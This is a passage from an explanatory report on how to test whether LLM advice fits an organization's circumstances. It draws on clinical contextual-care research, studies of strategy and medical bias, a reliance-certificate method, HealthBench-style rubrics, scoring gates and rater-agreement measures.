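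The study used only four cases, and every visit gave the doctor an opportunity to make a mistake, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary practice. *Contextualizing care* (Weiner, 2021) reviews later research that measured ordinary practice by asking real patients to carry recorders. Trained coders listened to each recording with the patient's medical record at hand and traced the case through the hint, the doctor's question, the underlying circumstance and the treatment plan. Across 601 visits, doctors adapted care to the patient's circumstances 59% of the time.

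The researchers also checked what happened to the patients afterwards. If the hint was a run of missed appointments, for example, a good outcome was fewer missed appointments. The assistants who looked up the outcomes did not know how the coders had rated the plans. Patients whose plans were adapted to their circumstances tended to have better outcomes. In a larger study of 4,496 recorded visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, about one more problem improved for every six that doctors addressed by adapting the plan. These results give some support to the assumption behind paired tests that advice is better when it takes a person's circumstances into account.

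Good performance on simulated cases may not carry over to real ones. Training improved how well medical students and residents worked with actors playing patients in a laboratory. But when researchers tested the residents with real patients carrying concealed recorders, the trained residents did no better than the untrained ones. A model that does well on short, tidy pairs could likewise miss the same constraint in a long conversation about something else.

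The actors' visits also show why scorers need to know the hidden facts. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that errors cost about $174,000 across the 399 visits, but only $8,745 (5%) was visible in the medical records. A reviewer reading in the record that the doctor had prescribed stronger asthma medication would see reasonable treatment for worsening asthma. Schwartz and Weiner had a commercial interest in the method because they owned a consulting company that offered such visits, though it had not yet paid them anything.

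### Strategy advice that barely moves

Strategic advice for companies is well suited to the same kind of test, because a plan that works for a start-up may ruin a conglomerate. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March, asked seven LLMs to choose between opposing strategies. According to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the study ran 15,000 simulations.

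The choices covered seven tensions. A company could explore new opportunities or exploit its existing strengths, centralize or decentralize, plan for the short or the long term, compete or collaborate, and change radically or step by step. It could also differentiate its products or sell standard ones at low cost (commodification), and use technology to automate jobs or to augment workers. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* varied the type of company and the prompt style, sometimes asking an open question and sometimes asking for pros and cons first.

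The models kept choosing the same side of most tensions. They nearly always preferred differentiation to low cost and augmentation to automation, and they preferred the long term even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. The models differed notably from one another only on exploration versus exploitation. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options, which can leave a company without clear priorities.

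Romasanta and colleagues found that adding detail about the company had a limited effect on the recommendations. The Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a marketing newsletter, reports that the added detail shifted them by about 11%. That figure could be the share of answers that switched or a change in percentage points, but most recommendations did not change under either reading.

The study has no expert answer for each company, so we can't tell how often the advice should have changed or read this result as a responsiveness of 11%. If differentiation were right for 90 of 100 companies, a model that recommended it every time would be right 90 times, and a model that switched for 30 of them would be wrong at least 20 times. Only the few companies that should compete on price would show whether a model takes a company's situation into account. The study is good evidence that the models have strong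 default preferences, but weaker evidence of how many companies would get bad advice.

To turn the study into a paired test, experts would need to agree on facts that reverse the right choice. For example, a company with three years of cash might be right to invest in a new product, while the same company with three weeks of cash should first make sure it can pay its staff. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the bias to models absorbing the pleasant or unpleasant associations of business terms from their training text. A tester could also check this explanation by replacing "commodification" with "sell a standard product at the lowest price", which leaves the strategy the same. If the model's choice changes, the word was at least part of the reason for its original choice.

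LLMs are more rigid on some subjects than others. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf, Meiler and colleagues asked 32 LLMs to recommend portfolios for 64 investors who differed in risk preferences, home country, views on sustainability, gender and experience. The models generally adjusted the portfolios to the characteristics that matter for risk, and larger models adjusted more than smaller ones. The researchers found no sign of discrimination by gender, which should not affect the advice. Models may do better here because textbooks explain how an investor's risk preferences should affect a portfolio, whereas strategists still disagree about when a company should centralize.

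### The reliance certificate

A tester without an answer key can still find out how far a recommendation holds as the question changes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) do this in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* for choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They want to measure "epistemic warrant", the range of settings in which a recommendation has support. Nobody can observe warrant directly, so they estimate it from the model's behaviour in four tiers of tests and record the results in a "reliance certificate".

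| Tier | What the tester changes | Example | Category if the choice first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question again | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording or the order of the options | Ask which device is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | The setting becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The setting becomes broader or shifts to a related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |
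| (none) | | The choice never reverses | Strong Warrant |

A recommendation has No Warrant if it lacks support even in the setting the user described. It has Conditional Warrant if it has support there but not in every reasonable narrower setting, Basic Warrant if it has support in all the narrower settings but not in every broader or related one, and Strong Warrant if it has support in all these settings. For each tier *k*, the certificate records the number of tests, *nₖ*, and the number of reversals, *vₖ*. The model passes a tier only if *vₖ* = 0, and passing a later tier cannot make up for failing an earlier one.

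Vardi and Sedoc tried this on two sets of questions. The larger set has 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics, none with answers that are easy to look up. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote variants of each question. Seven models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families then answered each original question ten times, along with about four rewordings, eight narrower versions and eight broader or related ones. In a separate check of 24 variants, most human raters chose the intended tier for 23 of them.

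Another 63 people answered the 100 original questions, with about 21 answers to each. Vardi and Sedoc expected people to agree more often when a recommendation has wide support, because when support is narrower they might be picturing different students. Agreement rose with the warrant category for all seven models, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for how long people took to answer, so differences in question difficulty don't fully explain it.

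The certificate also detects unstable answers that a model's stated confidence misses. One question asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence in their choice, then reversed it when asked the same question again or a reworded version.

The smaller set is closer to the decisions an organization makes. It has 40 questions on subjects such as hiring, hospitality and sourcing, in ten groups of four, with one question for each warrant category. Subject experts wrote half the groups and reviewed the other half. For all six models in this test, the average category the certificate assigned never fell as the experts' category rose, and the upward trend was significant for five. The certificate's category exactly matched the experts' on between 30% of questions, for GPT-4.1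 nano, and 60%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Putting every question in the same category would have matched 25%.

The experts had also named the better option on 30 of those questions. Whenever a model's answer to one of these 30 earned more than No Warrant, it agreed with the experts. This is encouraging, but 30 questions is a small sample, and GPT-4.1 nano earned more than No Warrant on only four of the full 40.

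The evidence is weakest for T3, the tier with broader and related settings. Separating Basic from Strong Warrant did not significantly improve the prediction of human agreement for any model, partly because few recommendations fell into the Basic category. The pass rule is also strict. If a model gave an arbitrary answer to 5% of the variants, it would pass all eight narrower versions only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time, so about a third of its sound recommendations would fail by accident. Reporting the number of reversals alongside the category, as Vardi and Sedoc suggest, makes these accidental failures easier to spot.

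Human agreement is also an imperfect measure. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, but both Claude models chose consistently enough to qualify for Strong Warrant. The people were also answering general questions, without seeing any organization's roster or budget.

### Why stable advice can fit badly

Suppose the hospital asks an assistant whether to patch the pump server tonight or to restrict its connections and wait. The assistant answers "patch tonight" every time, however the question is worded. It gives the same answer for a hospital with a night engineer, a hospital without one, and a hospital where the last reboot wiped the dose settings. This advice would receive Strong Warrant under the certificate if it also held in the broader settings. But following it at the hospital without a night engineer could leave a ward with no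 working system until morning.

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. They advise organizations to first try a model on a varied set of decisions and check whether nearly all of them receive the same category. A wide spread of categories would be reassuring, but the model's advice might still not change with the one constraint that matters to a particular hospital.

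An assistant that changes its answer when it learns about the roster would receive Conditional Warrant, two categories lower, but may be giving better advice. Its original recommendation was reasonable given how little it knew about the hospital, and the manager learns from the reversal what to find out before acting. If the choice depends on whether an engineer is on shift, the manager can check the roster.

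But the change has to go in the right direction. The certificate records reversals but not whether the new choice is correct, so an assistant that recommended the midnight reboot only to hospitals without engineers would also receive Conditional Warrant. Responsiveness requires the right answer in both cases in the pair, so someone who knows the setting has to supply the correct answers.

Someone also has to supply the settings. The main version of the certificate creates narrower questions by replacing a word or phrase with a more specific one. It might replace "hospital" with "children's hospital" or "rural hospital", but is unlikely to use "hospital whose head of nursing has not approved any downtime this week". Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting decision-makers add their own variants, and an organization that has already listed its constraints could draw the variants from that list. The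 certificate would then show which of the hospital's constraints affect the advice, and a local expert could judge whether they affect it correctly.

### Details that should not matter

Advice can also change when it shouldn't. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages but kept the medical facts the same. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the language more hesitant or more dramatic, or changed or removed references to gender. The researchers then asked four LLMs, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive resources such as a test. The alterations raised recommendations to manage at home by about 7% to 9%.

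An invariance score would count all those changes equally, but sending a sick patient home because of a typing error is worse than booking an unnecessary visit. The tester should therefore report how often the advice changes and in which direction. For the pump server, a typing error that turns "restrict the connections tonight" into "no action needed" is more serious than one that adds an unneeded backup.

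In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested social labels on a much larger scale. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency-department cases, half of them real, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details. One had no label, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or rich. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled as high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those labeled as having lower incomes.

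Income was also the detail that doctors in Weiner's study should have noticed. A doctor should prescribe a cheaper inhaler to a patient who cannot afford the usual one, but income does not affect whether a head injury needs a scan. A tester therefore cannot use the same lists of relevant and irrelevant facts for every question. For each recommendation, a local expert has to decide whether the fact should change the advice and, if so, which part.

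Both medical studies predate GPT-5, so their numbers may not hold for the models of late 2026. More recent evidence from outside medicine suggests that models have become steadier. On the 100 questions that Vardi and Sedoc used, GPT-4.1 nano reversed 78 of its recommendations when a question was repeated or reworded, compared with 47 for GPT-5.4 mini and 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models also differ in size, so age may not explain the whole difference. Some of the reversals are reasonable, because the questions include near ties, where a model may choose differently each time.

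Researchers at the University of Waterloo found that LLMs' advice depended heavily on whether a plan was already in place, a detail whose relevance is harder to judge. The university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes how they tested 11 models on more than 7,500 queries about subjects such as vehicles, home heating and climate policy. At least six models answered each query, for nearly 55,000 prompts in all. When the researchers asked whether to proceed with a plan, 70% of the answers were yes if the plan was already in place, compared with 34% if it was new.

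Some of that gap could be justified, since replacing an existing plan costs money and staff need time to learn a new one. A tester could isolate the bias by stating that keeping the plan and switching to it would take the same money and staff time, and then measuring the gap that remains. A large remaining gap would add to the worry that scoring fit rewards deference to existing practice.

### Giving the context to the evaluators

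All these tests vary the information given to the AI system. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also varies the information given to the people or models judging the answers. The researchers start from vague questions like those people often send to chatbots, and have an LLM generate follow-up questions with plausible answers. If the question is about patching a server, the follow-ups might cover the organization's size, its engineers' working hours and how long the server can be offline. The researchers then give this context to the model that answers, to the evaluators, or to both. Because an LLM invents it, the context can leave out constraints that only an organization's staff know about.

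The added context changed which model the evaluators preferred, enough to reverse the ranking of some pairs of models. Evaluators with context also relied less on superficial qualities such as style. The researchers compared answers written without context to answers written for particular users, and found signs that the models' default answers suit people in rich Western countries better than people elsewhere. When the prompt stated the context, models followed some kinds more closely than others.

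This approach works well alongside paired cases. Suppose two evaluators must choose between an assistant's plan for a midnight reboot and its plan for restricting the connections. An evaluator who knows nothing about the roster may reasonably prefer the reboot because it removes the flaw, but one who knows that the last engineer leaves at six should prefer the restriction. If evaluators choose the reboot whether or not they know the roster, their scores do not measure fit, even if they agree perfectly.

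## Scoring fit with expert-written rubrics

An evaluator who knows that the last engineer leaves at six still has to turn that knowledge into a score other evaluators could reproduce. The usual tool is a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, often with points attached. For the pump server, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the right patch and 5 for limiting the network connections before six, and subtract 8 for recommending a reboot that nobody on shift can carry out. Experts write the criteria once, and an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, can then apply them to thousands of answers.

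### How HealthBench awards points

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and some come from people trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply.

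Every conversation has its own physician-written rubric, with about ten criteria on average. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something good, and as little as −10 if it describes a mistake. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, with no partial credit, and the score for the conversation is

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ all the positive points available.

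Suppose a rubric offers 7, 5 and 4 points for good behaviour and deducts 8 for inventing a test result. A reply that earns the 7 and the 5 but invents a result scores (7 + 5 − 8) / 16 = 25%. A reply that only invents a result scores −50%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the overall score is the plain average across conversations, limited to 0–100%. A conversation with twenty criteria therefore counts the same as one with five.

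Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts come from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Adapts to local health care and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handles ambiguous symptoms and changing medical knowledge |
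| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices that information is missing and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognizes an emergency and directs the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles clinical documents and structured data |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%.

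The global-health and context-seeking themes come closest to testing fit. If a nurse in a clinic without a laboratory asks about a child with a fever, a global-health criterion could give points for a plan that needs no blood test, and a context-seeking criterion could give points for asking which drugs are in stock. But the conversation stops after the model's reply, so the score can't show whether the model would have used the nurse's answer. Testing for this requires a simulated user, like the customer in the Oracle project.

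Models improved quickly on the global-health items. In evaluation data that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, GPT-4o failed to adjust for global-health context 13.7% of the time, o1 7.1% and o3 6.2%. Of the two main GPT-5 models, the faster one failed 5.3% of the time and the one that reasons before answering failed 0.0% of the time.

That last figure comes from HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations scored only on 34 important behaviours about which physicians strongly agreed. According to OpenAI, the same GPT-5 model scored 67.2% on the whole benchmark and 46.2% on its 1,000 hardest conversations. Requiring physicians to agree keeps out eccentric criteria, but it also tends to keep out anything that only the staff of one clinic would know, such as which drug is out of stock.

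HealthBench no longer separates the leading models well. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on it, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to the much weaker Grok 4.3. The scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points out of 100, so the researchers left HealthBench out of their index of medical AI. The index does include its successor, HealthBench Professional, which provides more recent evidence on how models handle context.

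### What HealthBench Professional measures

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. In each of its 525 tasks, the model has to continue a conversation between a clinician and a chatbot. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* describes three uses: consulting on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and adjudicated them in several stages.

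OpenAI selected the tasks for difficulty. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that about a third of them come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a clinician would lose 40% of the value of an everyday answer. For a human baseline, OpenAI asked physicians to answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web.

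The April scores in the table are OpenAI's. The November scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which lists them as results without extended reasoning. The last two rows are ranges calculated from the category scores that Nie and colleagues published.

| Who answered | Score out of 100 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | April 2026 |
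| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.8 | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.1 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 to 67.0 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.4 to 72.6 | November 2026 |

Every task belongs to exactly one of five types of clinical work, so a model's overall score is a weighted average of its scores for those types and can't be lower than the lowest of them. GPT-6 Astra's lowest is 61.4, for research and teaching. Its highest score when the same tasks are grouped by body system is 72.6, so its overall score must be between 61.4 and 72.6.

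Small gaps between rows mean little, because different teams ran the tests with different settings. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because an evaluation had been misconfigured. But the gap of at least 17 points between GPT-6 Astra and the physicians is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Part of that gap may come from what rubrics count. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals. When they could build on answers from April 2025 models, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. The largest group of criteria measures completeness, so a doctor who writes two sentences that a ward can act on immediately earns few points. The physicians' low score is therefore weak evidence that their advice would fit a hospital badly.

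HealthBench Professional does correct for length. If *s* is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and *ℓ* is the number of characters in the answer, the adjusted score is

s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2000).

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and takes almost 9 points out of 100 from a 5,000-character one. This matters for fit because a model can collect points by listing a plan for every possible hospital, including those with a night engineer, those without one, and those with a spare server. The manager reading the answer at 11 p.m. then has to find the right plan. This tactic earns less under the adjustment but is still possible.

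### What a conversation leaves out about a hospital

A clinician might mention in a message that the hospital's scanner is down until Monday, that the pharmacy has only the tablet form of a drug, or that local policy requires a specialist to approve a treatment. If the rubric's author noticed the remark, the answer can gain or lose points for how it handles that constraint.

But the model and the rubric's author have only what the clinician typed. A message about a patient's kidney function usually doesn't include the night roster, the pharmacy's stock list or the name of the person who will object to a transfer. The original HealthBench is even further from any particular institution. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that it focuses on situations outside health systems.

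Nie and colleagues counted how often medical benchmarks test for this kind of information. They labeled 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints from five benchmarks by what each one assesses. Of these, 1,211 (52%) assessed medical accuracy, and 27 (1.2%) assessed adaptation to context and resources. About half the tasks came from HealthBench Professional.

On HealthBench Professional, the ten leading models had a median pass rate of 79.7% on context items, the highest for any of the eight kinds of item, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 85.9%. But there were at most 27 context items, so a single one is worth about 4 percentage points if all have equal weight. The models were weakest at gathering information and asking for clarification, with a median of 66.1%. They seem better at using a constraint that a clinician has mentioned than at finding out about one that the clinician has not mentioned.

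To test fit with these tasks, a hospital could add its own facts to them. For example, it might take a case about treating a blood clot, add that the pharmacy has run out of the usual drug, and have a local pharmacist revise the criteria. The criteria need revising because the original ones may still reward recommending the drug that the hospital doesn't have.

### Criteria that assume another setting

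Criteria can contain assumptions about the setting even when physicians from 60 countries helped write them, as they did for HealthBench. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives sexual and reproductive health information to women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 single-message HealthBench questions and scored poorly, although local health workers rated several of those answers highly.

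One question was about the cost of a contraceptive coil. Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals provide it free and that pharmacies sell the copper version for about 150 to 300 rupees. The rubric required the answer to mention US insurance coverage and give a price range in dollars. Another question was about which fish are safe during pregnancy. The chatbot recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, but the rubric was based on fish sold in the United States.

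Some of the low scores reflect fair criteria. Mentioning more than one country's prices is reasonable for a general chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives. In another case, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier was crying every day and asked about medicines and home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, while the rubric included a criterion for giving examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues count this as a mismatch because the chatbot's designers wanted it to refer such users to a doctor, but a clinician might still want it to say that effective medicines exist. The researchers don't count how many of the 244 answers lost points unfairly. Two of the researchers made the judgements themselves, in partnership with the charity that built the chatbot.

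*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. An LLM drafted the changes and cited its sources, a specialist physician accepted or revised them, and two other physicians checked the result. The physicians changed emergency numbers, drugs, insurance arrangements and clinical guidelines. In some cases they also had to change the logic of a rubric criterion. For example, one criterion concerned a cough syrup whose Japanese version has different ingredients, so replacing only the brand name would have penalized a true statement.

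The researchers then scored 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation. The two versions agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs of models. But among the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge repeated the same grading. The choice of rubric would therefore matter little to a buyer comparing models by rank, but a clinic that used the translated rubric to check individual answers would reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

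The process also took fairly little expert time. Specialists accepted the LLM's version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. A hospital could copy the method by giving an LLM its Context Brief and asking local staff to correct the drafts. This would probably save less time, because an LLM can look up Japan's emergency number but not why the head of nursing refuses reboots.

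Adapting the criteria does not settle how many points each should carry. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people assign its points by hand without explaining why one element outranks another. It proposes generating criteria automatically from medical guidelines and the evidence behind them. That would make it easier to defend giving a drug 8 points, but no guideline lists what a particular clinic has in stock.

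### Adding points, setting a gate or keeping scores apart

Suppose a rural clinic asks an assistant how to treat a patient's infection. The rubric gives 8 points for the right drug, 6 for the right dose, 6 for the warning signs that should bring the patient back, and 5 for choosing a drug that the clinic stocks. The assistant recommends the standard first-choice drug at the right dose and lists the warning signs, but the clinic doesn't stock that drug. The answer scores 20 out of 25, or 80%, even though the nurse can't give the patient the recommended treatment.

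Another assistant recommends a slightly less effective drug that is in stock, with the right dose and the same warning signs. It loses the 8 points for the first-choice drug but earns the 5 for choosing one in stock, so it scores 17 out of 25, or 68%. This plan would treat the patient, but it scores lower than the earlier plan, which nobody can carry out.

The rubric's author could give the stock item more points. If it is worth *w* points, the out-of-stock answer scores 20 / (20 + *w*) and the in-stock answer scores (12 + *w*) / (20 + *w*), so the in-stock answer scores higher only if *w* is more than 8. HealthBench's limit of 10 points would just allow this. But if the rubric also gave 4 points for explaining why the first-choice drug is best, *w* would have to be more than 12, which is over the limit. The author would have to recalculate the stock item's points every time somebody added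 a criterion about medicine.

A gate avoids this problem. The evaluator marks some criteria as essential and gives the answer a total score of zero if it fails any of them. Alternatively, the evaluator can report correctness and fit as separate scores. The table applies each method to the two answers above and to a third, which recommends a drug that the clinic stocks but that doesn't treat the infection. The third answer earns points only on the stock and warning-sign criteria.

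| Answer | All points added | Gate on stock | Correctness | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice drug, out of stock | 80% | 0% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Second-choice drug, in stock | 68% | 68% | 12 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Useless drug, in stock | 44% | 44% | 6 of 20 | 5 of 5 |

The gate correctly ranks the second-choice drug first. But it also ranks the useless drug above the first-choice drug, so the clinic needs another gate for whether the treatment works. The "fit" column has a similar weakness, since it records only whether the drug is in stock, not whether the clinic should use it.

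**Adding points** is simple and gives credit for partial success, which helps developers see gradual progress. But a high total, like an average in a measurement tree, can hide a failure that stops the whole plan.

**A gate** prevents this but loses information, because an answer that would work if the clinic borrowed one box of tablets gets the same zero as one that would poison the patient. A badly worded gate can also reject good advice. If the assistant suggests starting the second-choice drug tonight and collecting the first-choice drug from the district hospital tomorrow, a gate that requires the clinic to stock every drug would fail it. A better gate would require that the patient can get effective treatment in time.

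Gates also make scores fall quickly as the number of essential criteria grows. PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, gives AI agents 100 cases in a simulated electronic health record system. An agent completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and cases average almost seven checkpoints each. The ten leading models together passed 86% of the checkpoints but completed only 50% of the cases. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints and completed 62 cases. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent work alone should look at the number of completed cases, since a discharge with one missing order is still incomplete, but a developer deciding what to fix would learn more from the checkpoints.

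Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, propose a compromise between adding points and requiring everything. Their Chinese benchmark has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. An answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of them, and then it gets more credit for each further one. If it meets *s* criteria, its score is

max(0, s − 9) ÷ 21.

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores about 5%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. The researchers chose 10 as the minimum because physicians' answers met an average of 10.19 criteria in a sample of 285 cases. Across 11 models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, but the threshold scores ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%, because plain averages gave the models a lot of credit for meeting a few scattered criteria.

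The physicians' average is also a reason not to require answers to meet every criterion. If doctors met only a third of the criteria, hardly any of their answers would pass a test that required all 30.

Fit, however, depends on which criteria an answer misses as well as how many. An answer that meets 29 criteria and misses only the one about stock scores 20 / 21, or 95%, under the threshold method. That score is even more misleading than the 80% in the clinic example. However, Zheng and colleagues designed the threshold to measure how much an answer covers and do not present it as a test for deployment.

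Scoring correctness and fit separately shows what went wrong. An answer with 20 out of 20 for correctness and 0 out of 5 for fit needs a different drug, while one with 6 out of 20 and 5 out of 5 needs its medical content corrected. Two scores don't give a single ranking, so someone has to decide how much correctness the clinic would give up for a plan it can carry out. Evaluators also need to write enough fit items. If they write one item about stock and thirty about medicine, the correctness score will be fairly precise, but the fit score will depend on a single verdict.

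A clinic could combine the methods by using gates only for hard facts it can check, such as whether it can obtain the drug in time or whether the law allows a nurse to give it. It could then report correctness and fit separately, with the fit score covering constraints that are matters of degree, such as how much nursing time the plan takes. The clinic would still have to choose among the answers that pass the gates, but it could carry out any of them.

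### How to word the fit item

None of these scoring methods helps if the fit item measures something other than fit. Rubrics commonly ask whether advice is actionable, which many raters will take to mean that it gives clear steps. "Reboot the pump server at midnight" is a clear step, but a hospital with no engineer at midnight can't follow it.

Nie and colleagues labeled actionability separately from adaptation to context and resources, and models rank differently on the two. On HealthBench Professional, Gemini 4 Argon passed 89.1% of the weighted actionability items and 81.0% of those on context and resources, while GPT-6 Astra passed 75.7% and 85.7%, respectively. The comparison is uncertain because there are few context items, but it is a reason for evaluators not to substitute one score for the other.

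Prakash and colleagues found LLMs recommending secure Wi-Fi to people who share a network with their abuser. Their study of technology-facilitated abuse, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, scored answers on safety and actionability as well as accuracy and completeness. The additional criteria matter because advice in this field can be accurate, complete and easy to follow but still dangerous. For example, deleting a tracking app takes a few seconds, but it may alert the abuser that the victim has found it.

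The study is about individuals, not organizations. A person being tracked usually reads the advice, decides whether to follow it, carries it out and bears the consequences. At the hospital, different people read the advice, approve it and carry it out, and patients bear much of the risk. It makes sense to ask an individual "Could you do this?", but an evaluator at the hospital has to specify who would do what.

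The evaluator also has to choose how raters answer each item. A yes-or-no item forces a decision and works well for screening out plans, but a plan that needs one phone call can get the same answer as one that needs a new building. A rating of operational feasibility from 1 to 5 can show the difference, but raters may use the numbers differently. A 3 could mean "difficult", "feasible on some days" or "I don't know". Averaging makes this worse because it can hide an informed objection. If three raters give a midnight reboot a 5 and the only one who has seen the staff roster gives it a 1, the average is still 4.

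Raters disagree even about simple yes-or-no criteria. Pairs of physicians in the Japanese study agreed 75.6% of the time on whether an LLM's answers met the adapted criteria. Chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The criteria covered all aspects of an answer, so agreement about fit alone could be higher or lower.

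Evaluators should report both raw agreement and kappa, because raw agreement can look high when nearly all the advice is feasible. Suppose two raters each mark a random 95% of the answers "feasible" without reading them. On average, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0. The hospital needs to find the few plans that would fail, and these ratings would not help it do so.

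More specific wording can remove some causes of disagreement, though each version has its own problem.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Is the advice actionable?" | Clear steps pass even if nobody can take them |
| "How feasible is the advice, from 1 to 5?" | Each rater may picture a different hospital |
| "Could tonight's staff complete every step, with the equipment and approvals they have?" | Advice to ask for a new approval may fail, even if asking is the right thing to do |

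The last version is the best starting point for the pump server. Evaluators can fix its problem by counting a request for approval as a step, provided the plan also says what staff should do while they wait or if approval is denied. They should also ask which step would fail first, since an answer like "no engineer after six" is more useful to the hospital than a score of 2 out of 5. A separate item should ask whether the hospital would be right to follow the advice, so that a convenient but dangerous plan doesn't pass.

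Each item also needs a "cannot tell" option, like the one in NIST's ARIA pilot. A physician or engineer who has never worked at the hospital may have to choose it often.

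## Who can judge local fit

A rater who keeps choosing "cannot tell" is probably the wrong person to ask. For the pump server, an outside security specialist can judge whether restricting the network connections would contain the flaw, but not whether anyone could do it before six. The hospital's engineers know whether someone could, and the head of nursing knows what she would approve. An LLM judge has only the facts about this hospital that are in its prompt.

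Without an answer key, evaluators have to decide whose judgement counts for each item. It makes sense to ask specialists whether a plan is correct, and to ask the people who would carry it out, approve it or live with it whether it fits. Evaluators usually check ratings by whether raters agree, but agreement about fit is harder to interpret than agreement about correctness.

### When raters disagree about fit

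Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who score the same answers independently give the same scores. For two raters, Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that the Japanese HealthBench study reported, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. For ratings from 1 to 5, a weighted version counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

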